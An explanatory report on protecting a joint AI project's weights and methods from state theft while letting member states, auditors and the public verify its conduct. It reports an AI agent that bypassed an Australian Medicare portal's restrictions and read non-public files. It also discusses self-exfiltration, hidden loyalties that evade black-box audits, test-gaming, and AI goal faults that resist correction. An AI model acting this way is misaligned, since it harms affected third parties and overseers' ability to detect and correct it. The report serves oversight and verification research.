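# Protecting a joint AI project's model weights from theft while letting overseers check its conduct

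## What a joint AI project would have to keep secret, and from whom

In a joint AI project, several states together own or govern a single effort to develop frontier artificial intelligence (the most advanced AI systems), or one state runs such an effort with partners. The members would supply money, chips and people, and in return would expect a say in what the project builds and a way to check whether it follows the agreed rules. Such a project would also be an unusually attractive target for spies, so it would need strict secrecy, which would make its conduct harder to check.

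Nobody has settled what form a joint AI project should take. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists recurring proposals: an American-led "Manhattan project", after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb; a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states fund together; and an "Intelsat for AI", after the intergovernmental consortium that ran early communications satellites. He would rather have one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) while foreign governments and citizens buy shares in them. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging all Western AGI development into one project.

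*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes two agreements that would create a joint project under a new third-party institution. Under the first, two or more states pool resources to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and other developers may continue their own work. Under the second, states ban work on "systemically risky" AI, which could significantly affect humanity as a whole, everywhere except in a single cooperative project. The ban gives members more to check, because each needs to know what the others are doing in their domestic data centres as well as what the shared project is doing.

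No joint AI project between states is publicly known to exist. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort, and that no national government was either, as far as the public knew. As of October 2026, no group of states appears to have announced one. The evidence on what a joint project would have to protect therefore comes mostly from AI companies, which already hold similar secrets, and from untried proposals. A company is an imperfect stand-in because it answers to one home government and its owners are not usually suspected of planning to steal from it.

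### Three kinds of secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A rival state with its own AI programme would want them most, though criminals and terrorist groups could use them too. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can strip out the model's safety training and that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. The harm from a theft depends on the model. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China without the methods used to train it. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately put copies of it to work and wipe out the victim's lead.

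Model weights are too large to memorise. The files can run to terabytes, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a May 2025 article in the magazine AI Frontiers, and someone with unthrottled access can easily copy them. Their size makes it worthwhile to limit the speed of outgoing connections. At an illustrative physical limit of one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days, and at a tenth of that speed it would take about two and a half years. A speed limit works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the same boundary. It also does little about distillation, in which an outsider trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and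 know that nobody could extract its weights.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and human expertise, and warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some of them. Thiergart similarly says that a thief may need only a couple of lines of code. People can also carry these secrets in memory, and departing employees do so whether or not they mean to.

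Stolen methods would be most useful to developers that already have chips, including rival states and the member states' own AI companies. They would help a thief build later models, while stolen weights provide only one finished model. Thiergart notes that stolen methods also allow better-informed sabotage of the victim. Aschenbrenner made a reasoned guess that a lead in methods could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power. He also thought the secrets could be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a given company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms manage to keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. Unlike a joint project, however, trading firms don't have to admit inspectors sent by their competitors.

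The project would also have to keep facts about its conduct secret, including what it trains, which tests it runs and their results, where it deploys its models, and who made which decisions. A rival would want these facts to judge how far ahead the project is and when to hurry or strike. Thiergart argues that once two countries draw level and AI systems start doing much of the research, each country's incentive to sabotage the other rises steeply, and a saboteur would benefit from knowing when and where a training run will take place. Members would want the same facts when bargaining with each other. Nearly all of this information is short enough to remember. For example, someone who hears once that the board voted to deploy a model despite a failed safety test can repeat it.

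The project would have to disclose some of these facts to overseers, meaning anyone entitled to check its conduct. Overseers have little use for their own copy of the weights, but the evidence they need is among the project's other secrets. Harack and colleagues list training plans, training records and the models themselves among the things a checker may have to examine. A training plan that proves the project stayed within its limits also shows how the project trains. Harack and colleagues also point out that one can verifiably wipe a computer's memory after an inspection, but not a human assessor's.

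### How close developers are to stopping a state

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They catalogued methods of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five security levels to match. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 methods in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. Security level 1 (SL1) protects against amateurs, SL2 against professionals who attack opportunistically, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 against attackers between SL3 and SL5, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's 2026 report applies the same approach to algorithmic secrets, with 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels". RAND calls the newer framework descriptive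 rather than prescriptive, so it does not tell a developer which level to reach.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It also counts the AI model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, but leaves defences specific to that threat for later versions.

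AI Frontiers, in a correction to its article, says a project needs SL5 only if it is so strategic that it must keep out top-priority state operations. A joint project by several states to develop transformative AI would plausibly qualify. Forethought finds it unclear whether merging projects would improve security overall. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and more money to spend on each, but it gives rivals a stronger, and perhaps earlier, motive to attack. If it grows large enough, its many staff and buildings could leave it more exposed than several smaller projects.

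There is little public evidence of how secure AI developers are today. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own impression and that the companies do not publish their levels. Nevo wrote the same year, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that the United States was years away from being able to protect such systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against those states' most determined operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the companies at roughly SL3, though a newsletter is weak support for a general rating. The article also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised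 group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the group reportedly got in through an outsider's legitimate access, and a project with foreign auditors would have to grant a good deal of such access.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a cross-industry effort to make SL5 possible, but says that, on the default path, developers will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. The ten most important items include hardware that keeps weights protected while a model runs, a tamper-proof module to hold them, and protocols for auditing the security of AI companies, all of which still need work.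 Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits. The paper discloses this interest, but its support for auditing deserves somewhat less weight as a result. Its broader finding, that states pose a threat no company can handle alone, agrees with Nevo and the SL5 Task Force.

### What SL5 would demand of staff, networks and buildings

The fullest public account of SL5 in practice is the Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1, from March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it aims to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is preliminary and written for American companies, so an international project could not adopt it unchanged, but the project would face the same attacker and need most of the same engineering.

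The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances and is rescreened every 13 to 18 months. From the third level up, staff report their foreign contacts; at the fourth, they give notice of travel; at the fifth, restrictions continue after they leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including outside vendors, must be logged and continuously escorted. A visiting inspector would have to accept an escort or undergo fifth-level vetting, the project's most thorough.

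Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a state, and suggest that companies may need government help. A joint project would have to decide which government should provide it. Each member would have its own clearance system, and one member may suspect that a researcher another member trusts is a foreign agent. Government clearance suits AI companies poorly even within one country. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of its technical staff are not American citizens. According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are, by some counts, originally from China.

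The network would have no connection to the outside world. It would contain "weight enclaves", isolated sub-networks that hold the most sensitive models, each within one physical facility. Enclaves would run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and staff would not be allowed to write and run code interactively. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, applying the principle behind the 93-day calculation above, and any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The drafters admit that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which would particularly hurt a joint project. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, as far as security permits, so that no single government can seize the whole enterprise, but the SL5 rules may permit little of this.

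The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have no windows except where a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio emissions in, and pairs of interlocking doors stop one person from following another in. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside. Nevo expects a full-scale facility programme to cost tens of billions of dollars and recommends that the government own the sites.

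Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would bind only the small groups working directly on frontier models, since most work at an AI company requires no direct read access to the full weights. Aschenbrenner wanted all research staff inside secure facilities. They differ largely because they are trying to protect different things. Guarding a small group may be enough to protect the weights, but protecting the methods too means guarding everyone who knows them. Under the draft standard, the choice of building rules depends partly on whether theft of algorithms counts among the threats. The draft also places every access point to the SL5 network inside a secure area, which is hard to reconcile with Nevo's claim if ordinary researchers are to work on that network. A joint project whose members feared losing their methods to one another would probably end up closer to Aschenbrenner's version.

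### The overseers, and the member state's three roles

Three groups would have a claim to oversee the project, and each would need different information: the member states, the auditors, and the public in each member state, together with its legislature and courts.

Member states have the most leverage. In Bostrom's company-based model, foreign governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products on their own territory, and as a last resort seize any data centre there. Auditors have only the access they are given. The nearest current example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests unreleased models. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it access, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed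 more than 40 assessments. The arrangement is voluntary, with one government examining companies on its own soil. It shows that developers will let an outsider test a model before release, but not whether they would let in an examiner from a country they suspect of spying on them.

The last group a joint project might keep secrets from is the public. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and even they learned very little about it. Harry Truman, then vice president, did not know of it until he became president on Franklin Roosevelt's death. Forethought raises a further problem specific to AI. Having only one project would leave fewer outside experts with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice than having several competing projects. A single project would probably also make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in a model, meaning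 a trained disposition to serve a particular person or group.

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as highly verifiable even today, because international institutions tend to be designed to give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the common resources. They acknowledge that most precedents involved low stakes, but cite the European Coal and Steel Community as one that touched core state interests. The comparison holds for money and chips, but is less reassuring for weights and methods, because a member that inspects them could copy them.

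Each member state in a joint project is an owner, an overseer and a possible thief. As an owner, it has paid for the model and may feel entitled to a copy. As an overseer, it has a duty to inspect the project closely. It also has a reason to look more closely than that duty requires, because a member that leaves with the weights and the methods can carry on alone. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes placing a candidate on the staff and abusing access that the organisation approved. A member's seconded engineers and inspectors would have such access by right. The other members cannot prevent this by excluding those staff, because each member wants the same access for itself.

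To stop theft, vetting and escorts limit who may enter, signed code and sealed enclaves limit what anyone inside can examine, and the air gap and the bandwidth cap limit what information leaves. But an overseer has to send someone in, let them examine the evidence, and hear what they found.

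## What member states, auditors and the public need to be able to check

Six claims cover most of what overseers of a joint AI project would want to check. Researchers who study verification call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In a joint project, the prover would usually be the management or the state that hosts the data centres. The verifiers would be the other members, outside auditors and, for some claims, the public.

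### Six claims and the evidence for each

The evidence that only declared training runs took place is a record of what the project's chips did, including the training data, the code and the resulting models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, points out that such a record contains a developer's most valuable secrets. A declaration of how many chips the project owns and where they are is much less sensitive. An enemy could use it as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

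*The deployed model is the tested one.* The evidence for this can be a commitment to the weights, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If the fingerprints taken at testing and at deployment match, the model is the same, and nobody has had to reveal the weights. Someone still has to make sure that the fingerprint comes from the model that is actually running. The check also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

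*The safety case holds.* A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To check one, an auditor needs the full test results, the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion, and a chance to run further tests. These documents may describe what harm the model could do and how to bypass its safeguards, so publishing them in full would help attackers. Measurements alone can't settle a safety case, because experts have to judge whether the tests capture the danger. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate, unsolved problem, since a verifier could confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit without knowing whether the limit was right.

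Member states need to be able to check that nobody trained a secret loyalty into the model. Each has reason to suspect the others, since all of them would rely on a model that secretly favoured one. The evidence is in the training data and the model's internal workings, which are among the project's most closely guarded secrets.

*The models are used only within the mandate.* If the agreement limits a model to uses such as medical research and defence against cyberattacks, logs of requests and answers would show whether anyone had used it for something else. Records of who had access and how the project divided its computing power would also help. But the logs would contain members' secrets, such as a health ministry's patient data or an intelligence service's questions.

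*The security works.* Auditors would want to see the designs, the results of staged break-ins and the records of past incidents. The same material would help a thief, because it shows which weaknesses remain. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks an audit should cover, and want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including the AI systems it uses only internally.

### Why denials are harder to prove

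Most of these claims are denials that the project ran hidden training, planted a loyalty in a model, allowed a forbidden use or suffered a theft. Harack and colleagues explain why denials are harder to prove. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as detonating a nuclear weapon is the established way to prove that a state has one. To prove that it lacks a capability, the state has to supply a lot of varied evidence, and the verifier may still wonder what it left out. Similarly, a project can give a convincing account of what one of its research teams does, but can hardly show that no other team exists.

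Inspectors can check the project more easily if it declares its sites, chips and training runs. They can then compare the declared work with what they observe, and look separately for anything missing. Without a declaration, they would struggle to check even an honest project, because data on hardware use rarely shows what kind of work the chips are doing. An undeclared run would break the agreement whatever its purpose, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

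Baker and colleagues turn this into four checks that together would rule out a large violation:

1. The declared work happened as declared.
2. The declared work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. No undeclared chips exist in quantities that matter.

A project that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training records but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, the project will hide a data centre, so the regime as a whole is only about 40 per cent reliable.

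The third and fourth checks depend on the supply of chips being finite. If inspectors can match an hour of chip time to permitted work, that hour wasn't spent on forbidden work. Chips are easier to track this way than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space. The method fails if a state makes chips in secret, although Harack and colleagues note that money and skilled workers used for known production are not available for hidden production.

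Inspectors could account for nearly all of a project's chip time and still miss large-scale AI work. If a project owns 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of their time, the missing 3 per cent is equivalent to 3,000 chips running continuously. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips running for several months as large-scale AI work. Larger projects need more precise accounts because the same percentage represents more chips.

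Small violations are even harder to detect. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can need far less computing power than building the model did, and Baker and colleagues say that their methods do not necessarily catch small-scale work. Chip accounting could therefore give members good assurance that the project did not secretly build a second frontier model, but much less assurance that nobody secretly fine-tuned the first one.

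### How deep an overseer has to look

Overseers can have three kinds of access. With query access, also called black-box access, they send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. With access to internals, or white-box access, they can also examine the weights and the activity inside the model while it produces an answer. With access to training records and documents, they can examine data, logs, test reports and minutes, and usually interview staff. An auditor could have one kind of access without the others, for example by reading the minutes without access to the model.

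Secret loyalties show how much auditors' depth of access matters. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect a narrow secret loyalty, which becomes active only under a private condition. It follows earlier research that treats such loyalties as a risk factor for coups carried out with AI. Lamerton and Roger trained several small, openly available models to favour a politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally, then audited them using queries alone.

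Auditors who did not know whom a model was loyal to could not reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones, even when they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. Knowing the beneficiary helped, but most attempts still failed. Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data flagged planted examples, though less precisely when those examples were rarer.

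The experiment used small samples and models much smaller than frontier systems, and a more skilled attacker might produce training data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but they cite earlier work in which tools for examining a model's internals recovered a hidden objective after direct questioning had failed every time.

Auditors have an advantage in a joint project because the only likely beneficiaries are the member governments, the host state and the project's own leaders. They could test for each of these, but they would still have to guess the activating condition, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A member that wants real assurance will have to ask for someone to be given access to the training data.

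The table sets out what each depth of access would contribute to each claim.

| Claim | Queries | Internals | Records and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only declared training runs took place | No help with hidden runs | Can help match a model to its declared training | Essential, together with a count of the chips |
| The deployed model is the tested one | Can expose an obvious mismatch | Needed to fingerprint the weights | Show later updates |
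| The safety case holds | Can repeat some tests | Can help find abilities that the tests missed | Essential for the argument and the full results |
| Nobody trained in a secret loyalty | Weak, especially if the beneficiary is unknown | Promising, but not yet well tested | Training data is the best evidence so far |
| Use stays within the mandate | No help | Little help | Essential, above all the usage logs |
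| The security works | Little help | Little help | Essential, together with staged break-ins |

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The first level corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors cannot yet provide the fourth level, which members of a joint project would want if they suspected one another.

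Miles Brundage, whose institute works on AI verification, also co-wrote the Harack and Baker papers. The three works agree that verification needs deep access and could become practical, but they are not three independent opinions.

### What a member can learn by querying the model

Suppose the project lets every member query its model without limit and assures them that it has nothing stronger. A member that runs every test it can devise will learn at least some of what the model can do, but nothing about any other model the project may have. The assurance is another denial, in this case that a stronger model exists.

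Baker and colleagues distinguish between a promise to share a particular model and a promise to share the best one. To show that it has kept the first, a developer has to prove that the answers come from the model it named. To show that it has kept the second, it also has to prove that this model outperforms all its others. Testing a publicly available product cannot establish that, because the tester never sees the models the developer uses privately. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tests, perhaps from their wording or network address, and supply special answers. It could also deliberately weaken the version that members see.

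A member can still use queries to catch some false declarations, for example by getting a model to do something the project declared it could not do. But queries cannot show that the project is hiding nothing. For that, the member would need a complete list of trained models, backed by chip accounts, with test results for each model and proof of which one was answering its queries. The member would also learn from this list exactly how far the project had got, which the other members may not want it to know. Technical methods might one day let it receive only a yes or no instead.

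### The Medicare portal and the right to be told

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how little outsiders can see of a developer's internal work. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had an AI agent research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, US time, it bypassed the portal's restrictions, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

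OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese trade report, dates the discovery to 11 August. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap between discovery and notification by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

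Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days between the first access and OpenAI's email to Australia. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its own agent had done. It then knew for 30 days before it told Australia. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, but only a duty to report by a deadline would have dealt with the second. Another nine days then passed inside the Australian government, which is a reason to name in advance the person who must receive such a report. Tom's Hardware also notes that OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", so the outsiders with the most at stake may wait longest for a public account.

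The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. OpenAI, a private company, looked for the problem and reported it, whereas a state project might classify such an incident. But the case is directly relevant to the claim that models stay within their mandate. No official ordered the intrusion, the evidence was in the developer's logs, and querying OpenAI's public products would not have revealed it.

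The documents also show that a government's interests can differ from the public's. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, while the agency's staff were still investigating it. He may have had good security reasons, but if a joint project reported incidents only to its member governments, the public would have to rely on those governments to disclose them.

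### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for much wider disclosure. He thinks AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, may well arrive before 2030. He expects that whoever builds it will, by default, keep it secret for some months because leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. He guessed that the gap between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement was already three to nine months.

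His next premise is that secrecy leaves too few people to check the work. A few dozen people would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo then distinguishes between two kinds of fault in an AI's goals. The AI lets people find and correct the first kind, but tries to stop them from doing so with the second. He expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few faults of the second kind, and thinks a single one could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions. He thinks the most likely result is an AI with the wrong goals that a small group believes is safe. This premise has the least evidence behind it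 because it concerns systems that do not yet exist, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusions.

He calls secret development unethical as well as unsafe because, if the AI did obey, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over a government, or might be tempted into lesser abuses, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial for their earlier recklessness.

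The final premise is that secrecy achieves little. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

He would have developers publish their best internal test scores once their models pass an agreed threshold, keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He would also have them give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored query access to the models in internal use. He estimates that this would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety problem. He does not conclude that developers should release the weights.

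A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that these measures would speed up other developers considerably. Published scores and employees' remarks would point rivals towards the right research and help them raise money, and outside access would let them train their own models on the model's answers. The commenter thought rivals would learn things they did not already know, because American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry probably know most of it already, while the public, without credible sources, can dismiss it as hype. The first commenter remained unsure but agreed that more transparency would probably lead companies to spend more on safety.

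Kokotajlo's point about spying applies less well to a joint project. He assumes that foreign rivals will learn of the project's progress whatever it does, but a project that reached SL5 would have spent billions of dollars to prevent that. The better its security worked, the more a rival would learn from each disclosure. His worry about too few checkers is also weaker here, because several governments would read the reports, although each additional reader could leak them.

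Kokotajlo has a stronger case for some disclosures than for others. As he says, the argument of a safety case probably does little to help a rival build a model. Test scores are more useful because they show a rival what is possible and how far behind it is. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics measured how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and the reader who raised the objection suspected that the dispute might depend on the answer.

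## When proof of good conduct gives away too much

The dispute over Kokotajlo's proposals was about how much a project can safely tell the public. A harsher argument applies to everyone who might check a joint AI project, including its own members. It concludes that a project secure enough to keep out a hostile state cannot answer to anybody outside it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A project can stop a capable state from stealing its secrets only by restricting which people go in and what information comes out.
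2. Overseers can check the project only if people go in and information comes out.
3. The project can't both restrict these things and allow them, so either security or oversight must give way.

Premise 1 is close to what security engineers recommend. The draft SL5 standard relies on vetting, escorts, sealed networks and a cap on outgoing data. But these are limits rather than bans, and how much they hamper an overseer depends on what the project is protecting. Under the one-megabit-per-second limit, a one-terabyte model would take three months to send out, while an auditor's one-megabyte report would take eight seconds. A project worried only about its weights could therefore let out many reports. Training methods are harder to protect this way because a thief could fit one into a single report, so someone has to read everything that leaves to keep them secret.

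Premise 2 is also roughly true. Overseers can learn a little from outside, for example by tracking chip purchases or studying satellite images of a data centre, but they can't see what the chips are computing. To find that out, they need someone or something they trust to examine the project's records. But the records can stay in the building, and the examiner can report as little as "compliant" or "not compliant".

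The argument fails as a general proof at step 3, because access comes in degrees. The project has to compromise on security or oversight only if satisfying the overseers takes more access than it can safely grant. That may be true of some projects and not others. Political scientists have worked on the same question in arms control, where a state has to prove that it isn't building forbidden weapons but avoid showing its rival where to strike.

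### A floor and a ceiling on openness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors who check compliance also learn things that would help their own side in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Arms races are so expensive that both rivals should usually gain from an agreement to limit them. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely make one, since a state could always admit enough inspectors to prove that it was complying.

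Their model has two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as disputed territory. A begins each period either by making B an offer or by taking a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to let A monitor it and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can secretly spend money trying to arm itself. If the attempt succeeds, both states find out. If it fails, A may or may not detect it before B tries again.

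Without a deal, B arms whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, and it doesn't let inspectors in. It keeps them out so that A can't exploit whatever else they would see. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that B isn't hiding its arming at this stage, because A already expects it.

Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms in return. If B is open to monitoring, it has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

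δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period relative to this one (between 0 and 1) |
| λ | The chance that one attempt to arm succeeds |
| k | The cost of one attempt |
| τ_o | The chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is open to monitoring |
| τ_c | The same chance when B is closed and A has only its own spies and satellites |
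| W_n^B | What B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | What A and B can each expect after A punishes B for cheating |
| S | What the two sides together gain by keeping the deal: 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B, where 1/(1 − δ) is the total value at stake over all periods |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B a reward of at most S for complying. B forfeits that reward if the weapons work and everyone sees them, which has probability λ, or if the attempt fails and A notices, which has probability τ_o(1 − λ).

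Solving for τ_o gives the lowest detection chance that deters cheating, which is the floor on openness:

τ_o ≥ (δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B − S] − k) / (δ(1 − λ)S)

With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1, and a gain from arming (W_n^B − V_p^B) of 7, the floor is about 0.6, so inspectors have to catch at least six failed attempts in ten. If the gain from arming were 5, the floor would fall to about 0.38. The calculation holds S and V_p^B fixed, but in the full model they can change with openness and move the floor.

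If A's own intelligence already reaches the floor, so that τ_c is high enough, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, and the model adds a second condition:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W_o^A is A's expected payoff from a conflict while B is open to A's inspectors, and V_c^B is B's expected payoff if it shuts them out and the deal collapses. The total value at stake has to be large enough for a deal to leave A at least as well off as if it attacked using what the inspectors had learned, and B at least as well off as if it expelled them and armed openly. As inspectors see more, W_o^A rises, until A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The highest τ_o that still satisfies the condition is the ceiling.

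An open deal can exist only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8 (both numbers are invented), any level of openness between them will work. If the ceiling is 0.4 instead, no level will work, because B can still profit from cheating at any level below 0.6, and A would rather exploit the inspections at any level above 0.4.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and they would never need perfect inspections. The obstacle is therefore the other information that inspectors pick up, which negotiators can sometimes address.

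### Iraq, the interwar navies and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical settings whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Foreign intelligence could not do this alone, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated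 inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites tied to Saddam's security.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American officials treated the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is hard to establish, because it assumes that Washington would have accepted a clean report on a government it was trying to bring down. In a joint AI project, too, a member that blocks an inspection may be breaking the rules or protecting an unrelated secret, and the other members may be unable to tell which.

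Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to track because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Intrusive inspections could have dealt with this, and the Allies had already made them work in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to accept them at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and the Admiralty feared that inspectors would find out. France might then have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worthless. Britain was hiding its weakness from a friend as well as from its enemies. A member of a joint AI project might do the same if its contribution were smaller than it had claimed.

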